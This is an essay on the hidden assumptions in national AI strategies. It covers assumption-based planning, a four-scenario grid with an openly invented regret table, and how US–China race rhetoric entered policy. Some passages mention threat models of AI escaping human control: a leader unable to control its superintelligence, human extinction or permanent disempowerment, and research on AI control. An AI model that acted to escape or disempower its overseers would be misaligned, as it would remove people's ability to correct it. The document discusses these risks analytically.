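# What National AI Strategies Assume About the Global AI Race, and What Happens If They Are Wrong

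## National AI strategies and how to find what they assume

A national AI strategy is a published government plan that sets goals, funding and rules for artificial intelligence in one country or bloc. Canada issued what scholars usually regard as the first one in 2017, and China and Finland followed the same year. By the end of 2022, 68 countries had one. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) searched 205 states inside and outside the United Nations and found 95 with a published strategy by the end of 2025. Another 30 governments were drafting one. The paper counted only documents that dealt strictly with AI and covered the whole country, which excluded general digital strategies and plans for one industry or the armed forces. It included documents that met these criteria under other names, such as "action plan" or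 "policy framework".

Most of these plans promise money for research and training. The newer ones give more weight to compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Several governments have also set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. All these measures depend on expectations about the future. A government that funds a decade of training courses expects the skills to stay valuable for that long. One that builds no models expects foreign companies to keep selling theirs. Governments rarely write these expectations down, and if one is false, the measures that depend on it can all fail, even if officials carry them out well.

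### What comparative studies measure

Scholars have compared strategy texts mostly by theme. Faveri and Bhasin read 74 strategies, including updates, and recorded which goals, approaches and principles appeared in each. They left out strategies that were not publicly available in English. Support for national research appears in 71 of the 74 and ethical use of AI in 68. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23 and national security in 15, though Faveri and Bhasin note that governments often handle security in separate plans.

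One of their counts shows both the use and the limit of this approach. In 59 of the 74 strategies, the government aims to make its country a leader in AI. Nearly all of those plans will miss that goal if only one country can lead, but many could succeed if leading means being good at something in particular. The count doesn't show which meaning the governments had in mind, because it records the goal without the belief about the world that would make the goal sensible.

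In *How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article, Antoine and Chalmers scored the most recent AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They used the scores to build two scales. One compares the emphasis on ethics and regulation with the emphasis on growth and innovation, and the other measures the emphasis on delivery, such as public services and data infrastructure. The countries fell into four clusters, which do not match the usual division into American, European and Chinese models. The United States is grouped with Britain, Australia, Italy and Sweden, but also with Bangladesh and Ethiopia. China is grouped with India, Japan and Singapore, and France and Germany with Saudi Arabia and South Korea.

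That is a useful correction to loose talk about blocs. It also shows why similar themes are weak evidence of similar assumptions. American companies build many of the strongest models in the world, and Britain largely buys them. If Washington stopped foreign sales, most of the American plan would remain intact, but a good part of the British one could be undone. Yet the two texts land in the same cluster. Antoine and Chalmers warn that a country's place depends on which document is used to represent it. They used the American action plan of 2025, and the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere.

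Two other studies come slightly closer to identifying what strategies assume about the future. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examines whether the objectives of 15 to 20 strategies fit their policy instruments and the foresight methods behind them. But a government can use a foresight method, which is a way of thinking about the future, and still stake its budget on a single outcome. Researchers at George Mason University analyzed national policies with an algorithm that groups words that often appear together, and observed that the United States and China each present themselves as front runners in a race. This is a belief about the world, but word frequencies cannot show how much of either plan would still make sense if there were no race.

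### Assumption-based planning

At the end of the Cold War, RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for finding what a plan assumes. It did so for the US Army, whose planners had been projecting current trends into one most likely future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting instead with an existing plan and asking what has to be true for it to work.

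The report *Assumption-Based Planning* defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies a plan. An assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, so one can be prominent, expensive and false without being important. The Army, for example, expected to fight alongside allies and had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for that. But its operations would stay much the same if it fought alone in some instance, so the assumption did not count as important. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would be militarily effective, and this assumption was important because the whole concept would be in trouble if they were not. Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls assumptions of this second kind load-bearing.

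Assumptions are dangerous when they are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event within the period of the plan would break it. Without that time limit, every assumption would be vulnerable. Dewar explains what planners can do about these assumptions using the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. A signpost is an observable event that shows an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain when the plan assumes good weather. A shaping action makes an assumption more likely to hold, such as phoning ahead to reserve the table. A hedging action prepares you for an assumption's failure without making that failure less likely, such as asking a neighbour on Wednesday whether you could borrow a car on Friday in case your own breaks down.

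Suppose a government's hospitals use a foreign company's model. A new export rule covering AI services would be a signpost, and a treaty guaranteeing supply would be a shaping action. The hedge would be to keep the hospital software able to run on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

In the Army exercise, the RAND team used the method to list 23 assumptions behind a draft doctrine, 15 stated and eight unstated. Of the examples they published, they judged only the unstated ones arguably important. This is one document, assessed by the people who devised the method, but the pattern is plausible because planners have usually argued over the assumptions they wrote down. Dewar also describes a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning was surprised to hear this called an assumption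 and agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises a planning method has prevented.

### Premises, budgets and silences

The easiest assumptions to find in a national AI strategy are the stated ones, such as a claim in the foreword that the world is in a race or that AI will transform every industry by some date. The reader still has to check whether anything in the plan depends on them. If the government would fund the same laboratories and write the same rules without a race, the plan does not depend on there being one.

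When a strategy doesn't state its assumptions, Dewar and colleagues advise looking for them in the choices it makes rather than the qualities it promises. An army's promise of the highest-quality soldiers reveals no assumptions, because no army would plan for bad ones. But if the army stresses offence over defence, one can ask what sort of world would make that choice right. In an AI strategy, "trustworthy AI" is a quality, while paying for a domestic data centre when foreign capacity is cheaper is a choice that makes most sense if foreign capacity might disappear.

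A strategy's budgets and deadlines can show what it assumes. New Space Economy's *How Does AI Governance Work in 2026* (2026) reports that Canada's AI for All strategy, launched in June 2026, aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. This target is sensible if AI stays a tool that firms adopt one by one, if they can keep buying it, and if firms that adopt it in 2033 have not been ruined by those that adopted it in 2027. If AI systems were running whole companies by 2030, the percentage of firms "using AI" would measure very little. The target therefore depends on slow progress, though ministers may not expect it and may have chosen 2034 for other reasons.

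Critics of national strategies also make assumptions about the speed of AI. In *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry and Mishra (2026) object that many governments try to copy one generic "stack" of chips, compute, models and rules. They recommend that countries use AI to strengthen what they already do well, such as garments in Bangladesh and ports in Indonesia, and then move into neighbouring industries over five to ten years. They call that period realistic because it matches the time needed to train workers, develop suppliers and build standards. This timetable may well be right for garments, but it assumes that the pace depends on people and institutions rather than on the speed of AI.

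Silence is the hardest evidence to use, because every strategy leaves out almost everything and a missing topic proves nothing by itself. Dewar and colleagues recommend building a case in three steps: showing how the plan relies on something, showing how it would suffer without that thing, and then noting that the plan doesn't discuss what to do in that case. They also distinguish assumptions that planners never noticed from those they suppressed. One Army document assumed that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, which its planners had every reason not to raise. Likewise, a government that depends on American models may know that it does but find it undiplomatic to say so in print.

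The main objection to reading strategies this way is that they are political speech. *Who Can Change Course* (Tran 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, discusses the work of Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who describe national strategies as performative politics, meaning that the story a government tells about AI helps to bring that kind of AI about. On this view, a minister who declares a race may be trying to start one, or to get more money from the finance ministry, and it would be naive to treat the declaration as a forecast. A separate difficulty is that officials who do not know how fast AI will advance may write vaguely on purpose, so that they can change course later. A reader who extracts a firm assumption from a vague paragraph then faults them for being careful.

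A strategy's spending and rules reveal more about its assumptions than its prose does. Similarly, Tran points out that ethical wording in a strategy is not by itself evidence that the people affected can influence decisions. Dewar and colleagues observe that the more tentative a plan is, or the less it is limited by resources, the less it reveals about the trade-offs its makers accept. A vague sentence is easy to reverse, whereas a ten-year contract for a data centre or a law with fixed dates is hard to undo and works out well only in some futures. Vague wording therefore counts as a hedge only where the spending is flexible too.

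The reply has a limit, because budgets are not always deliberate. Old programmes survive by inertia, and coalition partners trade spending items that nobody would defend as strategy. Some national strategies have so little funding that there may be too little plan to test.

### Four questions about the future

Most of the load in national AI strategies falls on the answers to four questions.

Many officials hold the race assumption, which is that the United States and China are competing for one prize, and the first to reach it will keep it. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, also describes a contest between the two countries, but adds that private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. If the laboratories are also competitors, a strategy aimed only at the rival government overlooks some of the competition.

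One assumption to look for in a national AI strategy is how long a lead lasts. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* presents the case that it lasts a very long time. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, whoever has the best system also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage grows until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the country that holds it. This argument is weaker if rivals can copy each advance cheaply, because they then need not match the leader's research. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, treats the whole race as depending on the struggle between firms that guard their best capabilities and others that try to replicate them at lower cost. One common technique is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Kritik Bakış's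 *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Americans who put frontier innovation first assume that breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the reverse.

In a slow takeoff, AI advances over years and institutions have time to adjust, but in a fast takeoff they do not. Segal reports that many leaders of the top laboratories expect scaling laws to hold, meaning that performance will keep rising predictably with more computing power, data and larger models. In that case, superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers doubt this.

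One question is who will keep access to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, and everyone else has to buy, borrow or copy them. The question is most pressing for middle powers, states with real economic and institutional weight that do not build these models. One response is sovereign AI, meaning models, chips or data centres that a state controls itself. The oiip paper calls complete control structurally impossible for nearly all states, because one or two suppliers dominate several layers of the technology. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) accordingly uses "sovereign" more loosely, and recommends approaches such as specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the two superpowers. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers can compete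 and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is good advice as long as they can still buy frontier AI.

### The Carnegie grid

In October 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), which offers a simple way to combine these questions. It uses two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four worlds.

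Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large premium. Huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, laboratories learn to block distillation, and American export controls on chips hold, so the gap between American and Chinese systems widens quickly. The United States then has the motive and the means to restrict its best models, as it briefly did in June 2026. The names of the other worlds, and their order on the chart, suggest where they belong. Transform or Die would have fast progress and a small premium, with powerful AI available to nearly everyone, and the danger would be reorganising too slowly. Tiered Access would have slow progress and a large premium. Adopt for Advantage would have slow progress and a small premium, with good models cheap and the countries that use them best pulling ahead.

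The grid gives little detail about who the competitors are, and its two axes are not independent. Winter-Levy and colleagues concede that progress requiring a lot of compute may bring both speed and a large premium, and that the world may move from one quadrant to another. They judge that few governments or analysts "are considering the full range of possible futures". Some governments want sovereign models, some hope to find a chokepoint in the supply chain, others count on rapid adoption, and many have made no serious move. This is an expert reading of where governments have put their effort, and a government may have privately weighed all four quadrants before choosing one. Still, even a carefully considered plan is risky if it works in only one quadrant.

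They recommend looking for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well in many possible futures though it may be best in none. They favour leverage over the supply chain because it is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where middle powers have the most to lose. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes a similar search in climate policy for a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that is robust to uncertainty.

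### An invented example

An example with an invented country and invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. A middle power can adopt foreign models as widely as possible, invest in a part of the supply chain that others need, or build a sovereign model. Each plan gets a payoff from 0 to 10 in each world. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is the gap between the plan's payoff and that of the best plan for that world.

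| Plan | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt foreign models | 0 (7) | 7 (0) | 4 (2) | 9 (0) | 7 |
| Supply-chain leverage | 7 (0) | 5 (2) | 6 (0) | 6 (3) | 3 |
| Sovereign model | 2 (5) | 4 (3) | 5 (1) | 3 (6) | 6 |

Adoption has the highest payoff in the table but also the worst failure. In Chokepoint World, the foreign supplier cuts the country off and leaves it with nothing, whereas leverage would have earned 7. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would choose leverage.

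A government with firm beliefs may reasonably choose otherwise. Suppose ministers give Adopt for Advantage an 80% probability and divide the remaining 20% evenly among the other three worlds. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives adoption 7.9, leverage 6.0 and the sovereign model 3.1. If all four worlds are equally likely, leverage scores 6.0 and adoption 5.0. The two plans tie when Adopt for Advantage has a probability of about 44% and the other three worlds split the rest evenly. Ministers who agree on every payoff may therefore still disagree about adoption and leverage, because they differ over whether that probability is above 44%.

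Other payoffs would change the result. If the country keeps open-weight models ready for its essential services, and this raises adoption's payoff in Chokepoint World from 0 to 4, adoption's largest regret drops to 3, the same as leverage's. Adoption then has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of Adopt for Advantage is above 25%. A modest hedge can therefore help as much as switching plans. The government has to estimate the payoffs itself, and if it inflates them for the plan it prefers, the result will be biased toward that plan.

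### How fast AI is advancing in late 2026

Recent evidence that AI is progressing quickly is strong. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. Their letter said that these companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks. IFP, an American think tank, examined their case and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. Full automation would matter for every plan with a long timetable, because AI would then be doing the research that improves it. Segal cautions that further progress needs new breakthroughs and that unexpected bottlenecks could slow it, but the trend still weighs against any plan that needs slow progress. The effect on the frontier premium is uncertain. Faster research gives the leading companies better models,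 but whether the gap over open and cheap models widens depends on how quickly others can copy them.

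## How the idea of a US–China race entered policy documents

The American version of the race assumption began with a Chinese document, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council (the country's cabinet) published on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's English *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to build a first-mover advantage. It justified this goal by arguing that the major developed countries were already issuing AI plans and trying to seize the initiative.

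The council set three deadlines. By 2020 China would match advanced levels elsewhere, by 2025 "some technologies and applications" would be world-leading, and by 2030 China would be "the world's primary AI innovation center". It also admitted that the country lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

Four months later Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, described the plan to a Washington audience. In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, that they would be better than the Americans by 2025, and that "by 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI". He attributed all of this to the Chinese government. Three weeks later CNAS, the think tank that had hosted him, published a commentary. *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy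 Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025. The plan had set that goal for 2030, and for 2025 it had aimed to lead only in "some technologies".

The Americans were right to see a rival, since the council plainly did want to lead. But a country can be the main centre of a technology for a decade and then lose that position, unlike the winner of a race, who keeps the prize. Schmidt's forecast was also milder than his summary. He expected the American lead to last about five years and the two countries to be roughly level after that, and he recommended research funding and easier immigration. According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), he disliked the term "arms race", partly because it defines AI as a weapon.

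### The Sputnik comparison

Schmidt compared the moment to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence Sputnik Moment Is Now* (2017) reported that Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, made the same comparison and wanted the government to respond as it had to Sputnik. Schmidt cited NASA and the interstate highways as examples of what a national effort could achieve, although Congress had funded the highways a year before the launch.

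Sputnik also added to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s American intelligence estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet rocket production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead, and in September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. By then Kennedy had already expanded the American missile programme, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The race had begun on a false premise, but the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

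The parallel with AI is imperfect. Satellite images can show how many missile launchers a country has and where its large data centres are, but not whether its government intends to build a particular kind of AI. A mistake about intentions may therefore last longer than a mistake about missile numbers.

Some researchers warned early about describing AI development as a race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, argued that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. A year later the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, also flagged the "arms race" framing. The institute's *US China AI Race* recalls that the loudest voices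 came mostly from technology companies and the defence establishment. The institute also points to a precedent within AI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of anxiety about Japanese dominance, and the programme failed to meet its own goals.

### From a commission to chip controls

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defence bill. Schmidt chaired it, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists among them the chief executive of Oracle, the incoming chief executive of Amazon, Microsoft's chief scientist and the head of Google's cloud AI business. The Microsoft and Google commissioners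 abstained from two chapters of the commission's report because of perceived conflicts of interest.

The commission published its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* said the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners judged that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change, as quoted in ASIS's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. They asked for more research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The race was still for general technological and military leadership, which either country could win, lose and win back.

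In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, went further. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said computing, including AI, was one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. He argued that the US should seek as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips, instead of trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead as before. He was speaking at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Three weeks later, in October, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

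ChatGPT did not yet exist, and Sullivan's public case rested on military modernisation and economic growth. But Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes an exercise that Sullivan ran from the Situation Room in 2022 on how an AI arms race might unfold. The outcomes ranged from trade wars to real wars, and possibly included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do.

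### Three beliefs in one

After ChatGPT appeared that November, AGI became central to the argument. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, identifies three ideas that became popular in Washington in this period: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. People often accepted all three together, but each supports a different part of the policy.

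The assumption that AGI is near matters most for the chip controls. They slow Chinese companies now, but they also give China a reason to build its own chips. If AGI is three years away, the controls look worthwhile because the critical period ends before a Chinese chip industry matures. If it is fifteen years away, they may leave China with a better chip supply in that period than it would have had without them.

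A short lead matters more if AI progress is sudden. When systems improve gradually, a country six months behind has slightly worse AI and some time to react, but in a fast takeoff those six months could separate ordinary systems from superhuman ones. The third belief concerns what the leader can then do with its systems. Without it, AGI might resemble electricity, which greatly benefited the first countries to use it but didn't let them stop others from using it too.

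To use invented numbers, an official might see a 60% chance of AGI within a few years, a 50% chance that it would then arrive suddenly, and a 50% chance that the winner would then keep its dominance. The chance of all three is 15%. That official could still reasonably support chip controls, since even a 15% chance of permanent subordination is worth acting to avoid. But a national strategy would also need to work in the other 85% of cases.

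*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this set of beliefs the dominance doctrine and finds that it depends on a fourth, that the leader can control the superintelligence it has built. Someone who holds the other beliefs but rejects this one would predict human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which case a race would have no winner.

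Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the package in June 2024 in an essay called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of compute and energy. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on the spread of the technology. Much of his argument depended on a Chinese mobilisation that had not happened yet. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI and wrote about what would follow if and when it mobilised, so the most widely read statement of the race was partly a forecast that China would join one. The essay came nearly two years after the chip controls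 and cannot have inspired them, but it gave officials and investors a complete argument for policies already under way.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, accepts that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. But it argues that rivals, knowing this, would have every reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The more convincing the promise of such power, the more dangerous it becomes to sprint for it. The paper still recommends that the United States compete, by making chips at home and adopting AI in its armed forces. In January, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, who co-wrote the paper, had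 bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

### The same word, a different prize

The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race, including on the cover of its July 2025 action plan, but several of its leading advisers rejected the earlier view that the goal was to reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the president's chief AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

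The change reverses the logic of the chip controls. If the race is to build AGI, every advanced chip that reaches China helps a rival, but if it is for market share, a Chinese company that runs on American chips is a customer, and cutting it off creates a competitor. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that Sacks made the market-share argument and that the administration allowed some Nvidia sales to resume, to the dismay of many national security experts. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling the chips to mortgaging the country's future. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world.

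Officials did not completely replace the first prize. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks still saw a potentially existential race to develop advanced AI and believed regulation would make the United States fall behind. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on voluntary model reviews about three hours before the ceremony. Lawfare quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June. Here officials could use the race to argue against any delay without specifying the prize.

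### Did companies sell the idea?

Transformer's investigation and the paper it draws on trace how technology companies used the China argument to win policies they wanted. The investigation's author wrote the paper with Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim; Coleman Snell; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning. According to a New Yorker report cited in the investigation, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he told them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians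 that a state safety bill would let China take the lead.

OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and cites the country as a reason for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a line from the submission about a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030, the deadline in China's 2017 plan.

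According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers who favour regulating AI until he brings up China, and who then want American companies to win. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies an "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building AI, in the remarks of senators as well as the testimony of executives.

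This is good evidence that companies used the race argument and gained from it, but weaker evidence that officials believed in the race because companies told them to. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's author works. Coefficient Giving also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. The article therefore criticises its funder's grantees, which counts somewhat in its favour. But the critics are a small circle, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh for its claim that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the narrative.

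The other explanation is that officials reached the view for their own security reasons. He and Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", conclude that the framing comes largely from officials and policy experts who see AI's military and civilian uses as vital to national security. They treat commercial promotion as one of the critics' points. The chip controls support this explanation. They cost Nvidia sales, and the industry has lobbied against strengthening them, so a government that took its China policy from its largest technology companies would be unlikely to have started with them.

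Sullivan's later accounts also suggest that he had a strategic theory. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the Biden approach as competing hard while keeping the rivalry from becoming a conflict. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, he wrote that American policy had assumed for decades that China was running the same race a few steps behind. The two explanations can both be true. Security officials had reasons to worry about China, and companies then invoked that worry in arguments about facial recognition, copyright and state law, which were much less closely connected to it.

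### How the assumption travels between countries

The best-documented way the idea of a race entered policy documents is that each rival read what the other published. The State Council cited foreign plans in 2017, and Schmidt and the commission cited the State Council's. The effect continues. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the American action plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

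Governments also press their views on allies. Abiri describes American pressure on partners to deregulate and quotes Vice President Vance telling the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Two months later, the European Commission declared that it wanted to become a global leader in AI. The American pressure is well documented, but the Commission had its own economic reasons, and the timing does not prove that the pressure caused the declaration.

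Advisers clearly spread the idea within Washington. Jason Matheny worked on Schmidt's commission before joining the White House, and Transformer, following a report in WIRED, names him among several officials connected with the chip controls. There is much less evidence that advisers or shared templates spread the idea from one country to another. Kerry and Mishra's complaint that governments copy one generic "stack" would be consistent with this, but countries that face similar problems can also write similar plans independently.

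The evidence that neighbouring countries copied each other is mixed. Antoine and Chalmers cluster China, India, Japan and Singapore together, which could reflect regional imitation, but their other clusters cross continents. The clusters are also based on themes, which neighbours could share without sharing a belief about the race.

It is clearer how rankings brought the idea of a race into policy. In a paper for Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) identified the idea that AI development is a race as one of the field's dominant assumptions, and wrote that many states had made it policy to climb the international AI indexes. He found the indexes weak. The one from Oxford Insights, a consultancy, used ten equally weighted indicators, seven of which came from other indexes. Having a national AI strategy counted as much as the country's rate of internet use, so publishing a strategy was probably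 the easiest way to rise. Other indexes relied on LinkedIn users' self-reported skills.

Holland Michel does not count the states concerned, so this is an informed observation, not a measurement. Rankings also describe a different race from Washington's. An index ranks every country, and any of them can move up a few places the next year. In the American version, two countries compete for a prize that one of them keeps. A government in thirtieth place that borrows the American language also adopts that belief, which its own plan may not depend on.

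## The United States: winning a race against China

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan, and the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. On the plan's summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration calls it a roadmap for winning "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

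The word "sustain" reflects officials' belief that the United States was already ahead, so the plan is mostly about how to stay ahead and what to do with the lead. Its three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, each consist largely of recommended actions for federal agencies, with no sums of money attached. The plan therefore shows what the administration wanted, but not what it would have given up to get it.

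### What the plan takes for granted

Officials claimed in the introduction to the 2025 AI Action Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global AI standards and gain economically and militarily from doing so. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes and disputes this claim. The main measure that depends on it is an export programme. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose packages containing the "full stack" of chips, models, software, applications and standards, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would help close the deals (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Officials warned that countries that could not buy from America would turn to its rivals.

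This works if buyers find it hard to leave, which is plausible for chips and data centres because they last for years and need software written to fit them. It is less plausible for models. Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products show few network effects, meaning that they gain little from other people already using them. Many users switch between models based on cost and convenience. Selling the whole stack together is a sensible response, because the chips may keep a customer even if the model does not. If customers could leave easily, the exports would still earn money, but they wouldn't give Washington much say over standards.

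The plan's case for light regulation is that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Officials wanted agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money. They also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden. Trump repeated the claim about timing in a December 2025 order, writing that the country was still "in the earliest days" of the technology (Federal Register, 2025).

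Officials first argued that regulation was premature because AI was young. By October 2026 they were giving nearly the opposite reason, that AI was moving too quickly for regulation to work. In an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Scott Kupor, who helps lead the president's AI task force, argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately. The policy stayed the same when its stated premise changed, so it does not depend on that premise. It depends on the assumption that rules slow AI development and that speed preserves the lead.

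The plan also treats slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as the main obstacle to AI's benefits. It proposes test sites where companies could try out AI tools under relaxed rules, national standards for using AI in fields such as health care and farming, and access to frontier language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit. This premise fits somewhat awkwardly with a race to build the best model, because a better model will not help hospitals much if they cannot absorb the ones they already have. But the measures are useful under many assumptions, and a country that had lost its lead would want most of them too.

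The last premise is that today's advantage can become "an enduring global alliance". For this to work, American models need to stay ahead only long enough for other countries to build their data centres, armed forces and public services around American technology. Officials also wanted those countries to adopt American export controls. For allies that sold China what America withheld, the plan mentions secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington restrict goods made abroad with American technology. An alliance held together by such threats could last, but its members would have a strong reason to look for other suppliers.

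### The hedges

Several measures would make little sense for a government certain of winning. Officials asked the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, CAISI, to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects. This could reveal that a Chinese project had caught up, which would be the clearest sign that the United States had lost its lead. Officials also wanted the Pentagon to arrange priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. A research hub in the Labor Department would do scenario planning for "a range of potential AI impact levels" on jobs, and discretionary funds could pay to retrain workers displaced by AI.

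The plan acknowledges that frontier systems are poorly understood and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in war, which probably helped the programme get into a document about winning. The research would be just as useful to someone mainly worried about losing control of AI. However, the plan sets no date by which the research should succeed, and in a fast takeoff the date would matter a great deal.

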